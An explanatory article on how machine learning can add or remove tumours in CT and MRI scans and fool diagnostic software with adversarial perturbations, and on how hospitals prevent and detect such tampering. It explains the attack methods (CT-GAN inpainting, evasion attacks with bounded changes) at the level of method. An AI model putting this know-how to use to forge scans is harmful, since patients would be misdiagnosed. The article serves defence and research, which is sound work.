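# How machine learning can alter 3D medical scans, and how tampering is prevented and detected

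## How a scan gets from the scanner to a diagnosis

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce three-dimensional pictures of the inside of the body, which doctors use to diagnose cancer, stroke, heart disease, injuries and other conditions. The pictures are digital files, so anyone who can change the files can change what the doctor sees. Machine learning can now convincingly add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan or erase one from a sick patient's. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, gave the first full demonstration, on lung cancer in chest CT. By their figures, US hospitals and clinics performed about 79 million CT scans and 38 million MRI scans in 2016.

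To see where a change could slip in, it helps to follow one chest CT from start to finish.

### From the order to the report

*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual steps before a scan. The hospital registers the patient, a doctor orders the scan, and staff schedule it in the radiology information system (RIS), the software that tracks imaging orders and reports. The RIS produces a worklist, which the scanner's control workstation retrieves. When the patient arrives, a technician checks their identity against the details on that workstation, so that two people's scans do not get mixed up.

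The patient then lies on a bed that moves through a ring-shaped frame. An X-ray tube circles the body inside the frame, and detectors on the opposite side measure how much of the beam comes through. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, calls the measurement from each angle a "snapshot". A computer combines the snapshots from a full rotation into a cross-sectional image, or slice. The bed moves forward and the process repeats. A slice usually shows tissue 1 to 10 millimetres thick, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from NIBIB, the US institute for biomedical imaging. The slices, stacked in order, form a CT volume. MRI uses magnets instead of X-rays, but it also produces a stack of slices, and the files travel the same way.

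The control workstation, typically an ordinary Windows PC, sends the finished scan across the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the servers and connections that store scans and deliver them to radiologists. A large hospital may run more than one PACS and another archive that pools images from several departments.

A radiologist opens the scan in a viewer, a program for displaying medical images. The viewer may run on a workstation in the department, a computer at home, or sometimes in a web browser or on a phone. The radiologist scrolls through the slices, measures anything suspicious and writes a report, which goes back into the hospital's systems for the doctor who ordered the scan. Surgeons, oncologists and other specialists can often open the images too.

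After the scanner finishes, everyone works from the file it produced, and the radiologist normally has no second copy to check it against. If someone alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist unknowingly describes the altered version, and the treating doctor relies on that description. Mirsky and colleagues designed their attack to exploit this gap.

### Voxels and Hounsfield units

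A CT slice is a grid of at least 512 by 512 points. Because the slice has thickness, each point represents a small block of tissue called a voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel. A chest scan with 600 slices of this minimum size contains 512 × 512 × 600, or about 157 million, voxels. At two bytes per voxel, which is common for CT, the scan takes up about 315 megabytes before compression. Some scans have slices of 1024 by 1024 points, which makes them four times as large for the same number of slices.

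Each voxel holds one number, which records how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. The scale is the Hounsfield scale, named after Godfrey Hounsfield, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine for the invention of CT. It has two fixed points, water at 0 and air at −1000, and everything else follows from a straight line through them:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Here μ is the absorption the scanner measured for the voxel. StatPearls, an online medical reference, lists values of about −50 for fat, 30 to 45 for blood, up to 1000 for most bone and more than 3000 for metals such as steel. The viewer converts these numbers to shades of grey, and denser tissue looks brighter. Lungs are mostly air and look nearly black, so a nodule (a small lump that may or may not be cancer) stands out as a pale spot.

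A nodule is also tiny compared with the scan around it. If every voxel were a cube one millimetre across, a round nodule 10 millimetres wide would fill about 520 voxels, or roughly one in 300,000. At the finer spacing of many modern scanners, it would fill a few thousand. Someone who wants to change a diagnosis can therefore leave nearly all of the scan unchanged.

The same tissue can have different Hounsfield values on two machines, because the X-ray voltage, the scanner's design and the reconstruction software all affect them. An odd value by itself is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Scanners also leave distinct local patterns of fine noise. Tissue copied from another machine may not match the values or noise of its surroundings, which can help reveal the tampering.

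### What a DICOM file holds

Scanners, servers and viewers from different manufacturers can exchange scans because they share a standard, Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM). It covers the file format and the protocol for sending images over a network. A CT volume is usually a series of DICOM files, one per slice, although the format also allows many images in one file.

The DICOM Standards Committee's *Media Storage and File Format for Media Interchange* (2026) sets out the parts of a file in order:

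- a preamble of 128 bytes, which is all zeros unless some application has a use for it
- the four letters "DICM", which mark the file as DICOM
- a short block of identifying information, including the type of image, a unique identifier and the way the rest of the file is encoded
- the data set, which contains the details of the patient and the examination as well as the image itself

The descriptive fields are often called the header. The standard allows more than 4,500 of them, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020), and manufacturers can add private ones. The image still typically accounts for more than 99% of the file's size.

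Nothing in an ordinary DICOM file proves that the image is the one the scanner made. An optional field names the system that last wrote the file, but anyone who can rewrite the image can generally rewrite that field too. The standard also defines an optional secure version, which wraps the file in a cryptographic envelope. Depending on the algorithms used, the envelope can keep the contents secret, confirm where they came from and reveal any alteration. DICOM supports encryption but does not require it, according to *Web-Based DICOM Viewers*, a 2024 survey, so the actual level of protection depends on the products a hospital buys and how it sets them up.

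### At rest, in transit and in memory

A scan needs different protection depending on where it is. Scans stored on a server, a workstation or a disc are called data at rest. Scans moving across a network, for instance from the control workstation to the PACS server, are called data in transit. While a radiologist is reading a scan, a copy is also in the working memory of the viewing software.

Specialists classify these states slightly differently. Eichelberg and colleagues treat a scan in memory as a separate state, "in use", while Mirsky and colleagues group it with data in motion. Eichelberg and colleagues count a disc that a patient carries to another hospital as in transit, while Mirsky and colleagues count it as at rest. Whichever terms are used, software can encrypt a scan stored on a disc or crossing the network, but the viewer has to decrypt it to show it, so a hospital that encrypts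 all its storage and traffic still has to protect the radiologist's computer.

### Why integrity has had less attention

Security specialists classify threats by the property an attacker would destroy. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Availability means that authorised people can get the data when they need it. Integrity, in the definition the DICOM Standards Committee adopts, means that data "has not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". A stolen scan is a failure of confidentiality, a PACS server locked by ransomware is a failure of availability, and a scan with a false tumour in it is a failure of integrity.

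The word "unauthorized" matters in that definition because hospitals routinely change stored scans for legitimate reasons. Cawthra and colleagues list several examples: staff reject a poor-quality image, correct a scan filed under the wrong worklist entry, or delete files at the end of their retention period. A rule that treated every change as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

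Hospital security has concentrated mostly on confidentiality and availability, probably because hospitals feel those failures immediately. Privacy law makes a leak of patient records expensive. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, visibly stops work. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a figure that it accounted for half of all cybersecurity incidents in hospitals in 2017. An altered scan causes no outage and prompts no complaint, and if the alteration is done well, the resulting diagnosis looks ordinary.

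The difference shows in official guidance by Cawthra and colleagues, who rate how likely various threats to a PACS are when a hospital has taken no countermeasures. They rate every threat to confidentiality and availability "high". They rate alteration of stored data and interference with data in transit "moderate", although the same table warns that clinicians may not notice an altered image and may misread it. Mirsky and colleagues thought that healthcare policies in 2019 dealt mostly with privacy and neglected both availability and integrity. The spread of ransomware makes this criticism hard to maintain for availability, but it is still reasonable for integrity.

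### Tampered scans, synthetic scans and the models behind them

Injection means adding false evidence of disease to a real scan, and removal means erasing or shrinking real evidence of disease. Both produce a tampered scan, which is a real patient's scan in which a region has been changed. Some researchers name tampered scans after the mistake they could cause. For example, *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (Solaiyappan and Wen, 2021) calls a scan with an injected tumour "false malignant" and one with a removed tumour "false benign".

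A model generates a synthetic scan as a whole, and the scan shows no real patient. Swapping one into a patient's record would be a clumsy attack, since the body would not match the patient's build or earlier scans. A tampered scan, by contrast, keeps the patient's own ribs, heart and blood vessels. Research showing that software can recognise wholly synthetic images therefore does not show that it can find a few thousand altered voxels in an authentic volume.

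The generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, comes up throughout the research. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. Each time the discriminator succeeds, the training process adjusts the generator so that its next images are harder to detect. After training, developers keep only the generator. Most medical uses are benign. For example, researchers use GANs to reduce noise in scans, or to enlarge collections of training images because privacy law makes real scans hard to obtain.

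Diffusion models also generate images, but they do it by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to real images in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A text description, an outline or part of an existing picture can guide the result. Diffusion models usually need many passes through the network, while a GAN needs one, so they tend to be slower, but their training is generally more stable. They have overtaken GANs in most general image generation since the early 2020s.

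Either kind of model can perform inpainting, which means filling a blanked-out region of an image so that it fits its surroundings. Photo editors use it to remove a stranger from a holiday picture. The model bases the fill on what lies around the gap and on its training examples, which strongly influence the result. Tumours often attach to the lung wall or to an airway, so a tumour added to a scan has to join the neighbouring anatomy believably in every slice it crosses. Most manual editing fails at this, but inpainting solves the problem.

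### How to read a detector's score

Tampering detection software normally gives each scan a suspicion score, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. The detection rate is the share of tampered scans that the software flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of authentic scans that it flags. Research papers often call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

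Suppose a hospital tries a detector on 15 scans whose history it knows. The five tampered scans score 95, 88, 80, 62 and 35. The ten authentic ones score 70, 50, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 8 and 5. The results depend on where the hospital sets the alarm:

| Alarm at or above | Tampered scans flagged | Detection rate | Authentic scans flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
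| 60 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 35 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

With a lower threshold, a detector catches more tampering but also gives radiologists more false alarms. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. For example, a detector that flagged every scan would have a detection rate of 100%.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. An easier way to calculate it is to pair every tampered scan with every authentic one and find the fraction of pairs in which the tampered scan has the higher score. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and the tampered scan has the higher score in 46 of them, so the AUC is 46/50, or 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give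 1.0. Some papers multiply the AUC by 100 and would write 92. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a hospital has to run its detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform quite differently there.

### The order of a defender's work

It makes more sense for a hospital to study the attack before considering a detector. Knowing what an attacker can change, and what access and skill that takes, helps the hospital find where its own scans are exposed and decide which protections to fund first, based on which exposures could lead to real harm. The next step is to prevent tampering by controlling who can reach the scans and encrypting them. After that come digital signatures, which are codes that let a recipient check that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Detectors are for the scans that these measures miss, such as old files without signatures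 or images that someone altered before signing. They are worth installing only if the hospital has also decided who looks at a flagged scan, what they compare it with, and what happens to the patient's treatment in the meantime.

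## How published systems add and remove lesions

Before generative models, someone who wanted to put a tumour into a scan had to draw or paste it with a photo editor such as Photoshop, which took a skilled artist and plenty of time. Photo editors also handle one flat image at a time, while a tumour in a CT volume runs through many slices. CT-GAN, built by Mirsky and colleagues, alters a scan automatically in milliseconds. The speed matters because a radiologist may open a scan minutes after the scanner finishes it. Automation also helps because many PACS networks have no direct internet connection, so an outsider could not easily edit the images by hand.

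### Why pasted lesions look wrong

A forger can copy tissue from the same scan or from another patient's. Copying within one scan, called copy-move in forensics, could hide a nodule under a patch of healthy lung or repeat a nodule elsewhere. The copied tissue has noise from the same scanner, but radiologists look closely at every nodule they find, and two identical ones would be suspicious. Copying from another patient's scan, called splicing, avoids the duplicate but introduces noise from a different scanner.

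Both methods also have trouble joining a nodule to the anatomy around it. If a forger pastes a nodule over an airway, the airway stops at the edge of the patch and starts again on the other side. An artist would have to repair the break in every slice.

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether automatic splicing would be good enough. They cut ten real cancerous nodules out of scans, trimmed away the background, and used software to paste them into healthy scans. A radiologist who knew about the forgeries then tried to tell ten of these scans from ten with authentic nodules. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three authentic scans fake. The pasted nodules had severed airways, misaligned borders and patches of mismatched noise. The test had only one reader and twenty scans, but the result was lopsided, and radiologists who knew about the attack did much worse at detecting nodules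 generated by CT-GAN.

More recently, *MATS* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to outline pancreatic tumours in CT scans, first on real cases only and then with an equal number of copy-and-paste cases added. With the added cases, the overlap between the program's outlines and an expert's fell from 58.4 to 44.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Pasting had left visible artifacts at the tumour borders, and the program had probably learned to look for them.

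The failures above apply to crude pasting. *MSRepaint* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reviews more careful methods, which carry over some of the tissue around a lesion, match its brightness to the new scan, and bend the neighbouring anatomy to imitate the pressure of a large lesion. Researchers use these methods to enlarge collections of training images. A forger with time and skill could also use them, but generative models make that skill unnecessary.

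### How CT-GAN fills a small cube

CT-GAN cuts a small cube from the lung region of a scan, blanks its centre, uses a neural network to fill the gap, and puts the cube back in place. Everything outside the cube stays as the scanner recorded it.

Mirsky and colleagues trained one network to add nodules and another to remove them. They trained the injection network only on cubes with a large nodule in the middle. Software blanked out the nodule, and the network had to restore it from the surrounding tissue. Since every example had a nodule in the gap, the network learned to fill any gap with one, even in a cube of healthy lung. The removal network had the same design, but its examples contained only tiny, harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with nearly healthy tissue. The training examples determine what each network draws, so neither takes an instruction such as "add cancer".

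Both are conditional GANs. An ordinary GAN generates an image from random numbers, while a conditional GAN also receives some information that the result has to fit, in this case the tissue around the gap. The general objective is:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x\*, x)] + E[log(1 − D(x\*, G(x\*)))]

Here x is a real cube, x\* is the same cube with its centre blanked, and G(x\*) is the cube after the generator G has filled in the centre. The discriminator D takes the blanked cube and a complete one, and estimates the probability that the complete one is real. E is the average over the training examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the sum as large as possible and the generator to make it as small as possible.

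Suppose that early in training the discriminator gives real cubes a 0.9 probability of being real and filled cubes 0.2. With natural logarithms, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator cannot tell filled cubes from real ones, both probabilities become 0.5 and the sum drops to about −1.39. In theory training would end there, but in practice it stops short of that point, leaving differences that a forensic detector can look for.

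The discriminator receives the surrounding tissue as well as the filled-in region. Otherwise, the generator could succeed by producing a realistic nodule that didn't match the tissue next to it, which is how splicing fails. Given the surroundings, the discriminator can learn to reject a nodule whose edge cuts through a vessel, so the generator has to learn to join the two. This is also why the cube is somewhat larger than the region the network replaces.

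Working on a cube also made the problem small enough to solve. The best GANs of 2019 could handle images of about 2 million pixels, and a whole chest scan was roughly eighty times too large. A cube a few centimetres across was well within that limit and contained much less variety. The network had to learn what lung tissue looks like around a nodule, but it did not have to model the heart, spine and ribs except where they entered the cube. Cubes also helped with the shortage of data. Public collections with expert annotations held at most a few hundred scans, but the team could use every suitable nodule as an example.

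Mirsky and colleagues evaluated CT-GAN only on lung cancer, but they also show brain tumours that the same design added to MRI scans. They report that CT-GAN can also imitate growth by producing a nodule of a chosen size. Doctors usually order a follow-up scan when they find a large nodule, and they take growth as a strong sign of cancer. A second scan that agrees with the first is reassuring only if an attacker could not have altered both.

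### Earlier and simpler edits of 2D images

Becker, Jendele and colleagues had already altered flat images in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), adding signs of cancer to some breast X-rays and removing them from others. They used CycleGAN, a kind of GAN that learns from two unmatched sets of images, here healthy and cancerous mammograms. This is convenient because no hospital has pictures of the same breast at the same moment with and without cancer.

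CycleGAN trains two generators together. One turns healthy images into cancerous ones, and the other does the reverse. A rule called cycle consistency requires that an image sent through both comes back nearly unchanged. *Adversarial Augmentation for Enhancing Classification of Mammography Images* (2019), which used CycleGAN to make training images for a cancer detector, writes the rule as X ≈ G_X(G_Y(X)). Without this rule, the first generator could replace the patient's breast with a convincing picture of someone else's.

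Becker and colleagues first worked with very small images, and two of the three radiologists could not tell altered images from originals. In a second test, with about three times as many pixels per image, the changes made all three radiologists less accurate at finding cancer, but grid-like artifacts now made the altered images easy to recognise, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The higher resolution was probably not the only reason the radiologists did better, because they had seen the results of the first test and knew roughly what artifacts to expect. Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times the resolution of the test images, so in 2018 the method was far from usable on them.

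*Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) alters chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Its GAN redraws the whole image while keeping the features that identify the patient. This suits conditions too large or scattered for the small region that CT-GAN alters, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or diabetic damage across the retina. *Jekyll* can also make a disease appear to progress over repeated visits. Forgers can now use many methods besides this type of GAN. In *MedForge* (2026), a collection of forged 2D medical images, ten models were used to add or remove lesions.

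### Three generators on the same scans

Mirsky and colleagues tried CycleGAN in 3D before settling on their final design, but could not generate realistic cancer with it. They suspected that 3D anatomy was too complex for their few training examples, and that filling a gap is easier than translating one body's tissue into another style.

In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) did get a 3D CycleGAN to work, by training it to fill gaps too. It was one of three generators they used to build a large set of altered lung CTs for testing detectors. The original scans came from the same public collection that Mirsky and colleagues had used. Each generator received a cube with a blank centre and filled in the blank to match the surroundings.

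The first generator was CT-GAN, which Zingarini and colleagues call Pix2Pix after the 2D conditional GAN on which Mirsky and colleagues based it. Pix2Pix learns from matched pairs, which are easy to make by blanking the centre of any real cube. The second was CycleGAN, which learns from a set of blanked cubes and a separate set of complete ones. The third was a diffusion model, which receives the blanked cube as an additional input so that the new tissue fits around the edges.

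| Generator | How it learns to fill the gap | Nodules injected or enlarged | Nodules removed or shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pix (CT-GAN) | Restores blanked cubes while a discriminator compares the result with the original | 2,009 | 509 |
| CycleGAN | Translates blanked cubes into complete ones and back again | 2,220 | 1,016 |
| Diffusion model | Removes noise in steps, guided by the surroundings | 2,009 | 814 |

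The total is 8,577 altered samples, compared with 100 scans in the set from the CT-GAN study. Zingarini and colleagues included three generators mainly because each leaves different traces, so a detector that recognises one may do worse on another. They did not rank the generators by realism. The altered samples misled diagnostic software, but the researchers did not test them on radiologists.

The table's headings are "enlarged" and "shrunk" because the team usually made a small nodule large or a large one small, and seldom created one from nothing or erased one completely. They did this to make the changes less noticeable. Resizing can still change the diagnosis, because doctors usually regard a small nodule as harmless and a large one as a possible cancer. A nodule chosen for enlargement is already in a place where nodules occur, with vessels and tissue arranged around it. After shrinking,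 the radiologist still finds a nodule where an earlier scan or report mentioned one.

Comparing a new scan with older ones is a good way to reveal a nodule that has suddenly appeared or vanished. It works less well when a nodule has changed size, since real nodules do that too. The "removals" in M3Dsynth are mostly nodules that have been shrunk, so a detector reported to find them may do better or worse on nodules that have been completely erased.

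### The same edits for legitimate purposes

Most work on adding lesions to scans is meant to help develop diagnostic software, not to carry out attacks. Developers need thousands of scans in which an expert has marked the disease, and these are scarce, especially for rare or early tumours. A model that can add a realistic tumour to a healthy scan provides both the image and the tumour's exact outline.

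Researchers also have good reasons to remove lesions. Multiple sclerosis leaves bright spots in brain MRI that cause errors in programs for measuring the brain, so researchers have been filling them in since at least 2009. The early programs copied typical brightness values from nearby healthy tissue. Zhang and colleagues now use one diffusion model to both add and remove lesions. An outline marks the area to change, and a second input sets whether the model draws lesions or healthy tissue there. After each step of noise removal, the program restores everything outside the outline from the original scan, which keeps the new tissue consistent with the real brain around it.

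This system also deals with two problems that might expose an edit. It works through the brain from three directions and combines the results, which prevents lesions from jumping between slices. It can also alter several types of MRI image together. A brain examination usually includes more than one type, each showing tissue differently, so a lesion in only one could look odd. Comparing the types is still worthwhile, but agreement between them does not prove that a lesion is real.

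*Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (Kannan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places nodules directly in full-size lung CT scans. Earlier diffusion models produced either fine texture in a small crop or smoother, less exact texture in a whole scan. The new system works on a compressed version of the scan to save computing power, and its training penalises nodules whose spread of Hounsfield values differs from that of real ones. It can produce dense, hazy and mixed nodules. Systems like this make odd Hounsfield values an even weaker clue to tampering.

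Shi and colleagues' system lets users specify in text whether a tumour is solid or fluid-filled and whether its blood supply is rich or poor. One component plans the tumour, others choose a position, draw it and check the result, and the system redraws or discards tumours that fail the check. The team trained the main models on a single kind of pancreatic tumour, then adapted them to the liver and kidney by training only a small additional part, whereas CT-GAN would have needed training from scratch for each new organ.

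Some recent systems still use GANs. Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lung Nodule Image Synthesis Driven by Two-Stage Generative Adversarial Networks*, make lung nodule images with a GAN derived from Pix2Pix, and report that these images improved a nodule detector's accuracy by 4.6%. *FreeTumor* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a GAN because it can learn from scans that no expert has annotated. Only 2.3% of the 161,310 CT volumes collected for the work had tumours marked. After training, the discriminator is also used to discard unconvincing synthetic tumours. Defences should therefore cover output from both GANs and diffusion models.

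### How realistic the results are now

Several of these teams asked radiologists to sort synthetic lesions from real ones. Guessing would give 50% correct in each test.

| System and what the reader saw | Radiologists | Lesions per reader | Correct | Synthetic taken for real | Real taken for synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, tumours in five disease groups | 13 | 90 | 60.8% | 48.9% | about 30% |
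| Kannan and colleagues, nodule cut out | 1 | 100 | 66% | 40% | 28% |
| Kannan and colleagues, nodule in the full scan | 1 | 100 | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Shi and colleagues, pancreatic tumours | 4 | 40 | 56.3% | 72.5% | 15% |

These readers did only a little better than chance, even though they knew that some lesions were synthetic and Wu and colleagues told them where to look. A working radiologist has neither advantage. In a test for *Lung-DDPM+* (2025), a radiologist viewed pairs of chest CTs, one real and one synthetic, and identified the synthetic one about 64% of the time.

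The surroundings revealed the pasted nodules in the 2019 splicing experiment, but seeing the full scan did not appear to help the radiologist in the 2026 study by Kannan and colleagues. The radiologist gave 66 correct answers without the surroundings and 56 with them, a drop small enough to be chance with a single reader.

Radiologists judged 72.5% of the tumours from Shi and colleagues' system to be real, compared with 85% of the authentic ones. They tended to accept whatever they saw, so part of the 72.5% reflects that tendency rather than the quality of the images. Experience also makes some difference. The junior radiologists in Wu and colleagues' test were right 56.6% of the time, below the group's average. Some readers could still point to features that looked wrong.

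Training software on synthetic lesions tests their realism without relying on anyone's visual judgement. If the lesions lack the features of real disease, the software should get worse at finding real disease, as it did with the pasted tumours. With lesions from Shi and colleagues' system, the overlap score rose from 58.4 to 62.9. Wu and colleagues report that their synthetic tumours raised the detection of small, early tumours by 16.4% on average. But in Shi and colleagues' comparison, two other recent diffusion systems lowered the score to about 54. One of them had to learn from a single kind of tumour, and the other contributed tumours made for different data. A system may do noticeably worse on another hospital's scans than on those its developers chose.

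Small lesions are still difficult to generate. Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025) found in *NodMAISI* that an earlier general-purpose model often failed to draw nodules under a centimetre at all, even when given an outline. Their own version did much better. It generates the entire chest, so its output is a synthetic scan rather than a tampered one, but it can shrink a nodule while keeping the rest of the anatomy consistent.

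These tests measured only whether a fake lesion looks real, and as of 2026 it usually does. None of them included the patient's earlier scans, blood results or symptoms, any of which might contradict a fake tumour. Asking radiologists to be more suspicious would not solve the problem and could hurt patients. In Wu and colleagues' test, readers who were looking for fakes dismissed about three in ten real tumours.

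## Small changes that mislead diagnostic software but not the eye

An attacker can mislead diagnostic software without adding or removing a lesion. A neural network that detects disease combines evidence from a great many voxels, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a wrong result. Researchers call these changes an adversarial perturbation. They can make the software report a clear scan even though a radiologist can still see a tumour.

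Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to doctors' attention in a 2019 article in *Science*. They had attacked software that read retina photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, all of which are flat images. Later work covers 3D scans and models that process both images and text.

### How tiny changes add up

Call the scan x, the correct answer y and the software f. The loss L is a number that grows as the software's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) that does the following:

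maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every voxel i

The bound ε (epsilon) is the most that any one voxel may change, and a small ε keeps the alteration invisible. Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. If that range covers 4,000 Hounsfield units, an ε of 0.002 allows a shift of 8 units, about half the normal spread of values for blood. Some attackers instead limit the total change, or search for the smallest change δ that produces an error. An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as "no tumour", which is harder to produce than an arbitrary error.

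A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each voxel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold, here 0.80. Suppose the scan has only four voxels and ε is 0.02:

| Voxel | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | +0.02 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
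| 4 | −2 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.32 |

The original score is 1.20 − 0.40 + 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.90, which sets off the alarm. The new score is 1.16 − 0.42 + 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.78, which is too low to set it off. Each voxel changed by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.02 × 6 = 0.12.

That sum grows with the number of voxels. In an image of 256 by 256 points where every weight has a size of 0.01, an ε of 0.001 can move the score by 0.66. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by only about 0.003, because it pushes some points up and others down. Real diagnostic networks are not linear, but over such short distances they are often close enough to linear for the same method to work. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which an ε of 0.004 cut the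 accuracy of cancer classifiers to 25.6% on CT and 6.4% on MRI, both below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker needs access to the model itself to calculate the best way to change every voxel. Researchers call an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings. If they can submit images and see the model's answers, they can try many changes and keep those that make the answers worse. Otherwise, they can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that the hospital's software makes the same mistake.

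Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, compared white-box attacks on 3D scans with attacks developed on substitute networks. They trained six networks to outline organs or tumours and scored, out of 100, how well the results overlapped with an expert's outlines. One attack changed voxels individually, and another changed the scan's frequencies, meaning its coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. The table gives the average number of points lost. The ranges for substitutes show how much the loss varied with the choice of substitute.

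| Scans | Overlap before | Random noise | Voxel attack, model known | Voxel attack, substitute | Frequency attack, model known | Frequency attack, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, 30 scans | 77 | 0.7 | 41 | 1–4 | 56 | 32–48 |
| Abdominal CT, 1,112 scans | 78 | 1.3 | 48 | 3–6 | 59 | 42–50 |
| Heart MRI | 84 | 1.3 | 62 | 2–6 | 33 | 23–28 |
| Head and neck tumours, CT with PET | 73 | 2.3 | 39 | 5–16 | 27 | 6–10 |

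Keeping a model secret protected it well against the voxel attack but much less against the frequency attack, so a vendor can't rely on secrecy alone. The tumour scans, which matter most for cancer diagnosis, were an exception, because no attack built on a substitute model lowered the score there by more than about 16 points on average. A large model trained on many kinds of 3D scan also lost fewer points than the networks trained on a single collection.

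These results concern outlines, and software that outlines a tumour badly may still flag it, so the losses do not necessarily mean that it would miss cancers. Malik and colleagues judged how visible the changes were with a similarity score calculated by software. That score dropped noticeably on the heart scans, so a radiologist might have seen that something was wrong.

### Training software to resist

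*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026) tested both an attack and a defence on CT images read by a model observer, which is software that judges image quality in place of a person. Hospitals can use this software to find out how far they can lower the radiation dose before small objects become hard to see. The study used 30,000 flat CT images of a plastic test object, some containing a faint cylinder 3 to 7 millimetres wide. People had rated their confidence that a cylinder was present from 0 to 3 and marked its position, and the model had learned to do the same.

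The attacks were white-box. A quick, one-step method changed the model's rating on up to about 75% of images, at strengths the researchers considered imperceptible. That figure counts any change of rating, even from "certainly present" to the next level down, so it overstates how often the model would have missed an object completely. The model's estimate of position failed less often, in about 42% of cases at moderate strengths. A slower attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change succeeded about half the time on both tasks.

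The defence was adversarial training, which means training the model on perturbed images together with their correct answers. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, gives the general formula:

min over θ: E[max over δ: L(f(x + δ), y)], with δ no larger than ε

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. The network's weak points shift as it changes, so the perturbed images must be regenerated during training. Balli and colleagues retrained their model on images prepared in advance, and this did not help.

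With fresh examples, the slower attack's success on ratings dropped from 52% to 7%. The one-step attack almost never worked for ε up to about 0.01, but at around 0.1 it still succeeded about 60% of the time. The model performed its ordinary task as well as before. Adversarial training thus helped by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, but it did not stop the attack. The test object also lacks the variety of a human body.

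Results elsewhere are mixed. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) reports that a version designed for 3D scans made outlining software more robust to both voxel and frequency attacks. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a 2024 survey, describes a single perturbation that works on many different X-rays, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. It succeeded more than 80% of the time, and adversarial retraining largely failed to stop it. A hospital buying diagnostic software should ask which attacks the vendor has tested, at what strengths, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. Many vendors may have little evidence to offer, since the cardiology review found that few studies of heart software test it against attacks.

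### Cleaning the image first

A hospital usually cannot retrain software it has bought, but it may be able to filter images before the software processes them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested this kind of filtering on 2D ultrasound frames from 31 thyroid nodules. The attacker could submit images and see the outlines the model returned, but knew nothing else about the model.

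An attack that added noise resembling ultrasound's natural speckle cut the overlap score from 0.76 to 0.47. The best filter, which smoothed the image, raised it to 0.57, recovering about 36% of the loss. Averaging the model's answers over several rescaled and blurred copies of the image recovered 29%. A frequency attack did less damage, lowering the score to 0.65, but none of the three defences improved the score by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suggest that this attack's changes overlap with normal tissue texture, so a filter cannot easily separate the two.

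Even the 36% may be optimistic, because the attacker did not know about the filters or try to get around them. Still, filtering barely affected the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The results may not carry over to CT, which has different noise and a third dimension. Malik and colleagues found that in 3D scans most of the frequency attack's damage came from broad variations in brightness, which a light blur would leave largely intact.

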